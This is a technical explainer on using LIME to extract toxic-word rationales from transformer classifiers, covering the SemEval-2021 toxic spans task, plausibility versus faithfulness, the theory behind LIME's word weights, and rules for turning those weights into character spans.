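# Extracting rationales from transformer text classifiers with LIME: word weights, predicted spans, text length and faithfulness

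## From a label for the whole text to a span of words

Rationale extraction is the task of finding the words in a text that account for the label a classifier gave it. A classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes, such as toxic and non-toxic comments. Many of the best are transformers, neural networks such as BERT that developers train first on large amounts of ordinary text and then on labelled examples. A transformer classifier returns a label and a probability but doesn't show which words mattered. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method from 2016, estimates this without looking inside the classifier. It deletes or masks words at random, records how the classifier's output changes and gives each word a weight. Words with weights that pass a cut-off form the predicted span. Researchers have compared such spans with human judgement most directly for toxic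 and offensive language.

Moderators of online discussions are the obvious users of highlighted words. When a site receives too many comments to read, they may review only those a classifier flags. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval-2021 Task 5*, argue that highlighting would help them find the objectionable part sooner, especially in a long post. It could also help people whose comments are flagged. Xiang, MacAvaney and colleagues (2021), in *ToxCCIn*, point out that platforms often let users dispute such decisions, and a dispute is hard to settle when nobody can say what the decision was based on.

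### Plentiful labels, scarce spans

The word "rationale" first referred to the evidence that a human annotator highlights when labelling a text, as in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007). *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) applied it to short, coherent pieces of the input that a model selects and that suffice for the same prediction. In this wider use, a rationale is the part of a text offered as the reason for a classifier's label. A span is an unbroken run of characters, whether marked by people or predicted by a system, and one rationale may contain several spans.

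Labels for whole texts are far more common than marked spans. Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from news sites, has about 1.8 million posts with toxicity labels, but only about 10,000 of them have marked spans. The imbalance persists in newer work on other languages. *ToxiTrace* (Li, Shou and colleagues, 2026) used two Chinese datasets with 32,480 and 12,011 labelled texts, but had only 2,533 texts for testing spans.

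Marking the words that explain a label can take no longer than choosing the label. *ER-Test* (2022) reports a trial on 200 texts in which crowd workers took about 141 seconds to give a label, 110 seconds to mark an explanation and 263 seconds to do both. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) also cites studies in which asking for rationales added little effort, at least for some tasks. Spans are expensive mainly because the texts have already been labelled, so marking them means paying for a second round of work, and each new language or kind of abuse needs its own round. Rationale extraction is an attempt to avoid that expense by getting the words from a model trained on the labels alone.

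### What the classifier takes in and gives out

A transformer classifier does not receive words as such. A tokenizer first cuts the text into subword tokens: a common word usually stays whole, while a rare or misspelt one breaks into pieces. BERT puts a special classification token, CLS, in front of the text. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and a stack of layers recomputes every vector from all the others. As *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) describes, only the final vector of the CLS token goes into the last, linear layer, which yields the label. For two classes the calculation amounts to

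P(toxic | x) = σ(w · h + b),

where x is the text, h the final CLS vector, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

No term in this formula corresponds to a particular word, because the transformer's layers have mixed all the words into h before the linear layer is applied. In an older classifier such as logistic regression over word counts, the score is a sum with one term per word, so we can read off how much "idiot" contributed. LIME fits a simple additive model to the transformer classifier's behaviour around one text, which again gives a term for each word.

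BERT's vocabulary also contains a mask token. In the first phase of training, the developers replaced some words with this token and trained the network to predict them. A user of LIME can therefore remove a word either by deleting it or by replacing it with the mask token.

A model trained directly to tag words has almost the same architecture as the classifier. Ranasinghe, Sarkar and colleagues (2021), in *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, placed a linear layer on the final vector of every token and trained it to tag each one as toxic or not toxic. The predicted spans are derived from these tags. Training the tagger requires posts in which people have marked the toxic words, whereas the classifier is trained on one label per post, which doesn't show where the toxicity is.

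Lei and colleagues trained one network to select fragments of a text and another to predict the label from those fragments alone. They trained the two together, without any marked rationales. This method requires building a new model, whereas LIME works post hoc on a finished classifier and needs only its outputs.

### The SemEval-2021 toxic spans task

SemEval is a recurring series of language-processing competitions in which teams work on the same data. Its 2021 task on toxic spans has become the standard test for this problem. Pavlopoulos and colleagues, who organised it, started from about 30,000 Civil Comments posts that a majority of at least three raters had judged toxic. They asked new raters to highlight the word sequences responsible for the toxicity, and published 10,629 posts with these annotations. The length figures below are theirs and are in characters. The shares of posts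 without a span come from *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues, 2023).

| | Trial | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 690 | 7,939 | 2,000 |
| Average post length | 199 | 205 | 186 |
| Average span length | 10.8 | 13.1 | 7.9 |
| Average spans per post | 1.43 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| Posts with no marked span | 6.2% | 6.1% | 19.7% |

Most marked spans are single words, with "stupid" and "idiot" among the most frequent. Spans are shorter in the test set than in the training set, and posts with no span are three times as common. A cut-off tuned on the training posts will therefore tend to mark too much text in the test posts.

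The organisers assigned seven raters to each post, though some posts ended up with as few as two. A character counts as toxic if a majority of the raters highlighted it, so the official span is a composite and need not be the choice of any one person. To measure agreement they used Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p₀ is the share of characters on which two raters agree and pₑ the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction is needed because most characters are harmless. Marked spans cover 13.2 percent of a post on average, as Schouten and colleagues calculate, and two raters who each highlighted that share at random would still agree on about 77 percent of the characters. Kappa was 0.61 on a first sample of 35 posts and stayed above 0.55 on samples of up to 1,000, which the organisers call moderate and, for so subjective a task, reasonably high.

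Individual annotations can be odd. *NLRG at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Chhablani, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) discusses a post that ends by calling someone "dumb and ignorant", but the official span covers only "dumb". Other entrants found harmless words marked, toxic words missed, and repeated insults marked in one place but not in another. A system can lose points on such posts for a choice many readers would defend.

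Scoring works on characters. Let S be the set of character positions that a system selects in a post and G the set that people marked. Then

precision = |S ∩ G| / |S|, recall = |S ∩ G| / |G|,

and character F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Take a post that Chhablani and colleagues use as an example, "See a shrink you pathetic troll." People marked "pathetic troll", which is 14 characters with the space. A system that selects only "pathetic" has 8 characters, all of them correct, so its precision is 1 and its recall 8/14, or 0.57. Its F1 is 0.73. Selecting only "troll" would have given 0.53, simply because the word is shorter. A system that selects both words but not the space between them, as a token tagger typically does, loses a little recall and gets 0.96.

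The formula does not work when G is empty, so the organisers give a score of 1 if the system also selects nothing and 0 if it selects anything. They then average the scores over all posts. Under this rule, a program that never marks a character would score 0.197 on the test set, and a method that always marks at least one word cannot score above 0.803.

An empty G can also mean different things. The instructions told raters to highlight nothing, and to tick a box, if the comment was not toxic or if the whole comment should have been highlighted. G can also be empty because raters disagreed and no character won a majority. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, let annotators mark the entire sentence in their dataset of 11,498 annotated texts. Annotators did so in 33 percent of the texts that had a span. The correct answer for a text that is toxic throughout is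 therefore empty under one scheme and the whole text under the other, so scores on the two datasets are not directly comparable.

Entrants could either train a tagger on the marked posts or extract rationales from a classifier. Most chose tagging, which also scored higher. Those who chose rationales needed more data, because the task's posts are all toxic and training a classifier also requires non-toxic ones. Schouten and colleagues, who later tried both methods, added non-toxic posts from Civil Comments to balance the two classes.

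### Plausibility and faithfulness

Pavlopoulos and colleagues present their task as a way to show moderators which parts of a post made the system call it toxic. However, their raters identified the parts that make the post toxic, which may not be the parts that led the system to its decision.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. For a rationale made of words, plausibility means agreement with what people would mark, which character F1 measures. Faithfulness depends on what the classifier used to reach its output, whether or not that was sensible.

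A rationale can be plausible without being faithful when a classifier relies on a spurious word. Hate speech classifiers, for example, are known to react to the mention of a group. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* found this in a fine-tuned BERT and in a simpler model, and *Reproducibility Report* (2021), which re-examined that work, lists "muslim", "jewish" and "black" among the words concerned. Suppose such a classifier labels the sentence "My Jewish neighbour is an idiot" as toxic, and its output hardly changes when "idiot" is deleted but collapses when "Jewish" is. People would mark "idiot" as the rationale, so a predicted rationale of "idiot" would get a plausibility F1 of 1 despite being unfaithful, while the faithful rationale, "Jewish", would score 0. Only the faithful rationale would alert a developer that the classifier is going to flag harmless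 sentences about Jewish neighbours.

Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model made the prediction. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also think that no explanation of a complex model will be faithful in every case, and they ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead of classing explanations as faithful or not.

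The SemEval results support the warning. A plain list of toxic words, compiled from the training spans, came within six points of the winning system's character F1. The list involves no classifier, so the words it marks cannot be faithful to one. A good character F1 is therefore weak evidence that a rationale shows what a classifier relied on.

### Four premises

Using LIME to find the spans that people would mark rests on an argument with four premises:

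1. LIME estimates the word weights reliably.
2. The classifier's outputs on perturbed texts, meaning copies with some words deleted or masked, show how it treats the intact text.
3. The classifier relies on the words that people would mark.
4. The selection rule, which turns the weights into a yes or no for each word, separates those words from the rest.

LIME tries only a random sample of the possible deletions, so if its weights are reliable, a second run with different deletions should produce nearly the same ones. Even stable weights could mislead if the perturbed texts are unlike anything in the classifier's training data. A short text such as "See you troll" is still more or less English, but a paragraph with half its words missing is not, and the classifier's output on it may reflect the damage more than the loss of those particular words.

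The premise about what the classifier relies on concerns the classifier itself, not LIME. Schouten and colleagues state it as the assumption behind every use of rationale extraction for this task. It is plausible for obvious insults, because the labels came from people reacting to the words in the post, and a word like "idiot" is such good evidence of toxicity that training is almost certain to pick it up. But a classifier needs only enough evidence to get the label right, while people mark every insult they see. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, which used gradient-based word scores instead of LIME, a classifier trained on labels alone learned the most obvious toxic expressions but missed many of the others. They trained a model to concentrate its scores on target words, which were either the classifier's own highest-scoring words or a version of these that a large language model had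 corrected and extended. The model found 66 percent of the marked spans with the uncorrected targets and 86 percent with the corrected ones, although its precision was higher with the uncorrected targets, at 80 percent against 71.

The selection rule is hard to set because the number of marked words varies from post to post and is sometimes zero. People also mark phrases, such as "piece of crap", where "of" belongs to the span. Removing "of" is unlikely to change a classifier's output much, so a rule applied to each word's weight separately will tend to leave it out.

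Character F1 tests all four premises at once, so a low score does not show which of them failed. In the case of the Jewish neighbour, LIME could estimate every weight correctly and still score zero, because the error is in the classifier. Faithful weights require only the first two premises, which have to be tested on the classifier itself, without using anyone's highlighting.

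## How LIME gives each word a weight

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) base LIME on the idea that a classifier too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply around a single text. LIME fits a linear model, called the surrogate model, around that text and uses its coefficients as the word weights.

### From perturbed texts to word weights

LIME first lists the d distinct words in the text. The post "See a shrink you pathetic troll" has d = 6.

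For each perturbed text, LIME draws a whole number s from 1 to d, with every value equally likely, and removes s words at random. If s is 2 and the removed words are "a" and "troll", the remaining text is "See shrink you pathetic". LIME records this as a row of ones and zeros, z = (1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0), with a one for each remaining word. By default it collects 5,000 such rows, the first of which represents the intact text.

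Because LIME draws s this way, it tends to keep or remove words together. In a long text, a given word remains in about half of the samples, and two given words both remain in about a third. If LIME removed each word independently with probability one half, both would remain in only a quarter. Since s can equal d, about one sample in d is an empty text, or roughly 833 of the 5,000 samples for the six-word post.

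LIME then runs the classifier on every perturbed text and stores the output y, here the probability that the text is toxic. This step takes the most computation. Using 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues explained one prediction of a random forest in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. Explaining the 2,000 test posts of the SemEval task at the default setting of 5,000 samples per post takes ten million runs of the classifier.

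A text with most of its words missing is weaker evidence about the original, so LIME counts it less. It measures the cosine distance between z and a row of ones, which comes to 1 − √(1 − s/d) when s of the d words are missing. A kernel turns this distance into a sample weight:

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²)),

where ν is the kernel width. The code of the LIME library multiplies distances by 100, so its default width of 25 corresponds to ν = 0.25. The sample weight depends only on the share of words missing, and at the default width it falls off as follows.

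| Share of words missing | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample weight π | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |

The "local" in LIME's name is therefore a loose description. A sample with half its words removed still gets half the weight of the original text. For a long text, samples missing more than half their words carry about 18 percent of the total sample weight, so the word weights depend partly on how the classifier handles such samples.

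Finally, LIME fits the surrogate model by weighted ridge regression. It chooses the intercept β₀ and the word weights β₁ to β_d that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ zᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²,

where i runs over the perturbed texts and j over the words. The first part penalises wrong predictions, and more heavily for texts close to the original. The second part pulls all weights towards zero. The library sets λ to 1, which hardly matters with 5,000 samples and a few dozen words, though it can matter when a user saves time by drawing far fewer.

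A positive weight means that the word raises the probability of the label, and a negative weight means that it lowers it. An example from the LIME library shows how to read the sizes. A random forest that sorts newsgroup posts into atheism and Christianity gives one post a probability of 0.57 for atheism. LIME gives "Host" a weight of 0.14 and "NNTP" a weight of 0.12 towards that class, so removing both words should bring the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. Neither word has anything to do with religion, so the example also shows how LIME can reveal that a classifier relies on irrelevant words.

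This subtraction works only where the classifier is close to additive. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the classifier is strongly non-linear even near the text, a faithful linear surrogate may not exist. They suggest measuring the surrogate's fit on the perturbed texts, and the LIME library returns R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. A low R² is a reason to distrust the weights, but even a high R² shows only that the surrogate imitates the classifier well on perturbed texts.

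### How many words LIME reports

According to the LIME library's documentation, an explanation contains at most 10 words by default. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a limit because nobody can take in hundreds of weights at once. They picked the words with the lasso, a regression that drives many coefficients to exactly zero, and then estimated the weights of the chosen words by least squares. The current library uses a simpler procedure. If the limit is above six, it fits the regression on all the words and keeps those with the largest absolute weights. If the limit is six or fewer, it adds words one at a time. In both cases, it then fits the regression again on the chosen words alone.

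The second fit changes the weights. Words tend to remain together in LIME's perturbed texts, so a word kept in the regression picks up some of the effect of the words dropped from it. We calculate that, for a long text and a very wide kernel, each of ten retained words gains one twelfth of the summed weight of all the dropped words. This equal gain preserves their order but changes their distance from a fixed cut-off.

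There is no reason to keep the ten-word limit for span extraction. A post can contain more than ten offensive words, and a program can process a long list. Setting the limit to the number of words in the text gives every word a weight from a single model. The ferret library for explaining transformers does this automatically.

### Choices that a transformer forces

The LIME library's default settings suit a classifier that ignores word order. By default, LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together and gives them a single weight. A transformer processes each occurrence in context, so its prediction may depend on only one of them. In "You make me sick. My mother is sick too", only the first "sick" is part of an insult, but any cut-off on the weights selects both or neither.

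The documentation recommends switching this mode off only for classifiers that use word order, as transformers do. With the mode off, LIME gives each position its own weight and replaces words instead of deleting them. DIANNA's *lime_text*, a wrapper around the library, turns the mode off by default.

The standard replacement is the invented string "UNKWORDZ". BERT has no single token for it, so the tokenizer breaks it into several meaningless pieces, and the perturbed text can have more tokens than the original. It is better to use the classifier's own mask token, as ferret does automatically.

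Deleting a word can affect the classifier differently from masking it. Deleting "not" from "You are not stupid" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, but if the word is masked, the transformer may infer what is missing. Deletion also moves every later word forward. ELI5, another library with its own version of LIME, offers a placeholder that avoids this by preserving the token count, according to its documentation. However, BERT's pretraining includes the mask token, while its training as a classifier usually does not. The two methods give different results, according to a comment in ferret's code. Ferret so far supports only masking because its programmers have not decided how to handle texts left empty by deletion.

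LIME implementations also differ in what they count as a word. The LIME library splits a text at every run of characters other than letters, digits and underscores. It therefore splits "sh*t" into "sh" and "t", and gives emoji and exclamation marks no weight, however much the classifier relies on them. ferret avoids this problem by using the classifier's own subword tokens, but a misspelt insult may consist of several tokens, and many perturbed texts will contain only part of it. The user also has to combine the tokens' weights before deciding whether the word belongs in the span. ferret also masks special tokens such as CLS in some samples, then sets their scores to zero afterwards.

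Newer libraries also sample differently from the original. ferret draws as many samples as the square of the number of tokens, up to 5,000, so a ten-token text gets 100 samples out of 1,024 possible combinations. Interpreto draws 100 samples by default, regardless of text length, and perturbs each word with probability 0.5. It also fits the surrogate to the classifier's logits, the scores before σ converts them to probabilities. This matters when the probability is close to 0 or 1. If removing a word lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.99, the probability changes by only 0.009 but the logit changes by 2.3. Two researchers who use LIME on the same classifier and text can therefore measure rather different things.

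### What the weights converge to

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) proved in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that, as the number of samples grows, the word weights approach fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the text and LIME's settings. They analysed the library's default sampling and kernel but left out the step that selects ten words.

Their general formula is long, but it simplifies when the text has many distinct words and the kernel is so wide that all samples count equally. If f is the classifier's output, the weight of word j is then approximately

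βⱼ ≈ 3 × (E[f | word j present] − (1/d) Σₖ E[f | word k present]).

The first term is the mean output over the perturbed texts that still contain word j. The second is the average of these means over all the words. A word gets a high weight if the output tends to be higher when that word is present than when a typical word is present.

For example, a classifier might output 1 if the text contains "idiot" and 0 otherwise. Its mean output is 1 over the samples that keep "idiot". Any other given word survives in half of all samples, and both it and "idiot" survive in a third, so "idiot" is present in two thirds of the samples that keep the other word. The typical mean is therefore 2/3, and the weight of "idiot" is 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1. For this classifier the result is exact at any text length and kernel width, because a linear model that gives "idiot" a weight of 1 and every other word 0 reproduces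 the classifier perfectly.

Mardaoui and Garreau also show that when a classifier is the sum of two others, each word's LIME weight is the sum of its weights for those two. This lets them analyze more complicated classifiers, such as a small decision tree that outputs 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". With a wide kernel and a long review, "food" gets a weight of about 0.7 and the other two words get about 0.2 each. They also study a linear classifier that scores words by TF-IDF, a measure that is high for words frequent in the text but rare elsewhere. They find that a word's LIME weight is about 1.36 times its real contribution. LIME ranks the words correctly because this factor is the same for all of them.

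A method that failed on keyword rules would be useless for transformers, so LIME's success on them is reassuring but modest evidence. In the version of LIME for tables of numbers, a variable that the model ignores provably gets a weight of zero. Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove the same for words, though in the simple classifiers they studied, the weights of irrelevant words are close to zero.

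### Several insults in one text

Toxic posts often contain more than one insult, and any of them might be enough for the label. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if at least one of m particular insults is present and 0 if none is. The wide-kernel formula gives the weight of each. When one of the insults is present, the mean output is 1. When an unrelated word is present, the output is 0 only if all m insults have gone, which in a long text happens in a share 2/((m + 1)(m + 2)) of the cases. The weight of each insult is three times this difference:

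β ≈ 6 / ((m + 1)(m + 2)).

Suppose instead that the classifier needs all m words, as it might for a threat whose words are harmless on their own. The mean output is 2/(m + 1) when one of the m words is present and 2/(m + 2) when an unrelated word is present. The difference is again 2/((m + 1)(m + 2)), so the weights are the same.

Both calculations follow from Mardaoui and Garreau's result for products of indicators, which are 1 if a word is present and 0 if not. They hold for long texts and wide kernels. Mardaoui and Garreau also give exact expressions, which allow the same calculation at the default width. If u is the share of words that remain, the weight is the kernel-weighted average of uᵐ(1 − u) when all m words are necessary, or of u(1 − u)ᵐ when any one of them suffices, divided by the kernel-weighted average of u(1 − u). The second and third rows below come from this calculation,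 again for long texts.

| Number of words, m | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide kernel, either classifier | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Default width, all m words necessary | 1 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Default width, any one word suffices | 1 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The any-word case matters most for finding spans, and LIME's behaviour there is partly desirable. If a post contains five insults, deleting one would not change this classifier's output, so a method that removed one word at a time would give each insult a score of zero. LIME gives all five a positive weight, because some of its samples also leave out the other four. The insults therefore rank above the harmless words, and people would mark all five as well.

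At the default width, LIME gives each of the five insults a weight of about 0.05 and a lone insult a weight of 1, although the classifier is equally certain of both posts. A fixed cut-off of 0.1 would therefore find the lone insult and miss the other five. The five weights also add up to only about 0.25, although removing all five insults lowers the classifier's output from 1 to 0.

A word's weight can thus be small because the word matters little or because other words have the same effect. The weight also doesn't show whether deleting that word alone would change the label. With a wide kernel and two insults, each insult has a weight of 0.5 whether the classifier needs both or only one. Deleting one would change the label if both are needed, but not if one is enough. A narrower kernel separates these cases better because it relies more on texts with few words missing, but it pushes the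 weights of redundant insults closer to zero.

The shrinkage also depends on how LIME samples. If each word were removed with probability 1/2 and all samples counted equally, the weight in both cases would be 1/2ᵐ⁻¹, or 0.002 for ten insults instead of 0.05. Drawing s uniformly, as LIME does, produces many more texts in which nearly all the insults are gone, and in these texts a single remaining insult affects the prediction.

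### How many samples, and how wide a kernel

Mardaoui and Garreau's theorem includes a number of samples that guarantees weights close to their limits. For a classifier whose output lies between 0 and 1, it is enough to have

n ≥ 2⁹ × 70⁴ × d⁹ × e^(10/ν²) × log(8d/η) / ε²,

where ε is the largest acceptable distance between the estimated weights and their limits, taken over all words together, and η is the acceptable probability of exceeding it. Take a text with 30 distinct words, the default width, an error of 0.1 and a probability of 5 percent. The formula then gives more than 10⁹⁵ samples, and LIME uses 5,000.

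LIME may need fewer samples than this bound, which is sufficient but not necessary. Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that the bound grows much too fast with d. When they explained the same restaurant review 100 times, the weights for small decision trees clustered around the predicted values with 5,000 samples but varied wildly with 50. For linear classifiers, the predicted weights were as accurate for a review with 52 distinct words as for one with 29. These tests don't show whether 5,000 samples are enough for a transformer, whose output can depend on the words in much more complicated ways, so a user still has to compare repeated runs.

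Taking more samples does not help with the choice of kernel width, because the weights converge to different values at different widths. In one example, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the word "came" had a negative weight at a width of about 10 on the library's scale and a positive weight above 20. In their experiment with a decision tree, changing the width from 5 to 35 altered the weights slightly but kept the words in the same order. They know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. According to ELI5's documentation, neighbourhoods of different sizes can also yield opposite explanations. If a word's sign depends on the width, the classifier treats texts with few words removed differently from texts with many removed, and a single weight cannot show this difference.

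### Weights in a small attention model

In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) applied the same theory to a classifier that is closer to BERT than keyword rules are. It has a single layer of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. For each position t, the model computes a value vector vₜ, which carries the token's content, and an attention weight αₜ, which sets how much of that content reaches the CLS token. It adds up the products αₜvₜ and passes the sum through a final linear layer W. The model runs several of these units, called heads, in parallel and averages their results.

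For a word at position t, Lopardo and colleagues derive the approximation

β ≈ (3/2) × the average over heads of W(αₜvₜ − α′ₜv′ₜ),

where α′ₜ and v′ₜ are the attention and value that the replacement token would have in the same position. They use the token for unknown words, but the same reasoning applies to a mask token. LIME thus compares what the word contributes to the output with what its replacement contributes. A word gets a weight near zero if the two are about equal, even if the classifier makes heavy use of the word. Masking is not a neutral way of removing something, and Lopardo and colleagues accordingly call for care in choosing the replacement.

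The formula also shows why LIME weights can differ from attention weights, which are often displayed instead. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot distinguish a word that supports the label from one that counts against it. They also leave out the layer W. If W cancels a token's value, the token has no influence however much attention it receives, and its own contribution drops out of the LIME weight.

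The factor 3/2 appears to be a mistake. The proof averages over the number of removed words as if every number were still equally likely given that a certain word has survived. Survival makes it more likely that few words were removed, which Mardaoui and Garreau's calculation takes into account. With that correction the factor is 1, which is also what LIME returns for any classifier that adds up contributions from its words. The error scales all the weights equally, so it doesn't affect their order or the comparison with the replacement token.

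The theorem's assumptions limit it more seriously. It requires all tokens in the text to be distinct and treats tokens and words as the same thing. It also requires the text to be much shorter than the model's input window, which has 256 positions in the experiments. The model fills the empty positions with padding and, unlike a standard BERT classifier, lets the padding receive attention. In the proof, padding receives most of the attention, so replacing a few words hardly affects the attention on the rest, and the words' contributions add up. In a model that ignores padding, replacing one word redistributes attention among all the others.

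Lopardo and colleagues tested the formula on film reviews that did contain repeated words. Over the full test set, the distance between LIME's weights and the predicted ones averaged 0.808, which is hard to judge without knowing how large the weights were. They have no formula for deeper models, where approximation errors can build up from layer to layer, so for a six-layer classifier they compared LIME's weights with the average attention in the first layer. In the one review they present, the correlation was 0.67 after they dropped the signs of LIME's weights.

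## How word weights become predicted spans

LIME returns a weight for each word, but character F1 compares sets of character positions. A program therefore has to select the words to keep and then find the characters they occupy. Either step can change the F1 score even when the classifier and the weights stay the same.

### Rules for choosing words

The simplest selection rule keeps word j if its weight βⱼ is at least a fixed threshold θ. A threshold of 0.1 roughly means that a word passes only if its presence raises the surrogate model's probability estimate by at least ten percentage points. The same threshold is stricter for posts in which several insults have the same effect, because LIME then gives each insult a smaller weight.

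Developers usually tune the threshold instead of fixing it in advance. They try many values on posts with marked spans and keep the one with the highest average score,

θ* = argmax over θ of (1/N) Σₚ F1(Sₚ(θ), Gₚ),

where N is the number of posts, Sₚ(θ) the characters that the threshold selects in post p, and Gₚ the characters that people marked.

A top-k rule keeps the k words with the highest weights, where k is either the same for every text or a share of the text's length. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, point out that because the rule ignores how large the weights are, it can drop a word that scores almost as high as the last one kept, or keep a low-scoring word to reach k. A top-k rule also marks something in every text, even where people marked nothing.

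A program can also keep adding words, highest first, until they account for a chosen share ρ of the total. Counting only positive weights in the total, it keeps the smallest number k of words for which

β₍₁₎ + β₍₂₎ + … + β₍ₖ₎ ≥ ρ Σⱼ max(βⱼ, 0),

where β₍₁₎ is the highest weight, β₍₂₎ the next highest, and so on. With ρ at 0.7, this rule keeps one word if a single insult has nearly all the weight, and two if two insults share it equally.

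Before applying the threshold, the program rescales the weights by dividing each one by the sum of all the weights in the text, so that they add up to 1. If the sum is positive, this has the same effect as multiplying the threshold by the sum, so each text gets its own threshold and the words' ranking by weight stays the same.

Rescaling partly corrects the shrinkage caused by redundant insults. Five redundant insults with weights of about 0.05 each fall below a threshold of 0.1, but rescaling raises their weights to 0.2 each, so they pass. However, m insults with equal weights get 1/m each after rescaling, so they all fall below a threshold θ when m is greater than 1/θ.

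Rescaling the weights by dividing them by their sum can distort them when some are negative. Weights of 0.30, −0.20 and −0.05 add up to only 0.05, so rescaling inflates them to 6, −4 and −1. If the sum is negative, all the signs flip and the program selects the words that count against the label. Dividing by the sum of the positive weights alone avoids both problems.

### From chosen words to character positions

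If LIME assigned weights to subword tokens, the program must first rejoin the tokens into words and combine their weights. Suppose a tokenizer splits "troll" into "tr" and "oll", with weights of 0.17 and 0.11. The sum is 0.28, the mean 0.14 and the maximum 0.17, so a threshold of 0.2 keeps the word only if the program adds the weights. Adding fits the surrogate model best, because removing both tokens lowers the model's prediction by the sum of their weights. Taking the mean makes misspelt insults less likely to reach the threshold, since they tend to split into many tokens.

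A program that applies the threshold before rejoining tokens into words may mark only part of a word. Schouten and colleagues sampled errors that two gradient-based methods made when the classifier was trained on one dataset and applied to posts from another. Word fragments contributed to 16 percent of the sampled errors, and to 10 percent when the datasets were swapped.

The program next looks up where each word starts and ends. Many transformer tokenizers provide these positions, but the LIME library's default output is a list of words, which the program still has to find in the text. A plain string search can match letters inside other words. When Schouten and colleagues matched posts against lists of toxic words, their program found "ho" and "lame" inside "somehow blame". Matching only whole words prevents this. The positions must also refer to the original text, so a program that deletes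 symbols or double spaces before classification must track how far each character has moved.

Benlahbib, Alami and Alami (2021), in *LISAC FSDM USMBA at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, give an example of the whole procedure. They applied LIME to a linear support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, and kept words with a weight of at least 0.13. In "Please people, stop using these silly, stupid emoticons", the weights were 0.42 for "silly" and 0.23 for "stupid", and no other word reached the threshold. Counting from zero, "silly" occupies positions 32 to 36 and "stupid" positions 39 to 44. The list they print also contains position 38, the space before "stupid". An error like this slightly lowers a system's precision and is easy to overlook.

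Finally, the program may fill gaps between selected words, since people often highlight a whole phrase, including the spaces. Pluciński and Klimczak (2021), in *GHOST at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, calculated that spaces make up 9.54 percent of the marked characters in the SemEval training set. To fill the gaps, the program usually joins any two selected spans that are at most n characters apart. With n = 1, it includes the space between neighbouring words. With n = 2, it also includes a comma followed by a space.

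Pluciński and Klimczak tested this on a BERT model trained to tag toxic words. On their validation posts, character F1 was 0.6720 without filling, 0.6735 with n = 1 and 0.6730 with n = 2. The gain is small because most marked spans are single words. Schouten and colleagues tried n = 0, n = 1 and a value large enough to join everything from the first selected word to the last. Of the four LIME settings for which they list tuned values, n = 0 did best in three and joining everything did best in the fourth.

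Gap filling does not solve the problem of small words inside a phrase. n has to be at least 4 to join "piece" and "crap" across "of", and a value that high will also join words that just happen to be near each other.

### One sentence under different rules

Take again the post "See a shrink you pathetic troll.", in which people marked "pathetic troll". Suppose that LIME produced these weights, which are invented for illustration:

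| See | a | shrink | you | pathetic | troll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

A weight of 0.12 for "shrink" is realistic. Chhablani and colleagues analysed this sentence with Integrated Gradients, which scores words by the classifier's gradients. They found that "shrink" influenced two models trained on marked spans, although neither included it in its prediction.

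The marked span has 14 characters, at positions 17 to 30. A threshold of 0.1 selects "shrink", "pathetic" and "troll". These words have 19 characters in total, 13 of which are in the marked span, so precision is 13/19, recall is 13/14 and F1 is 0.79. The table shows the results of other rules, with and without filling gaps of one character.

| Selection rule | Selected words | F1, gaps left open | F1, gaps filled |
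|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at least −0.01 | all six | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Weight at least 0.1, or top-3 | shrink, pathetic, troll | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Weight at least 0.2, or top-2 | pathetic, troll | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 70 percent of the positive weight | pathetic, troll | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Weight at least 0.3, or top-1 | pathetic | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Rescaled weight at least 0.5 | none | 0 | 0 |

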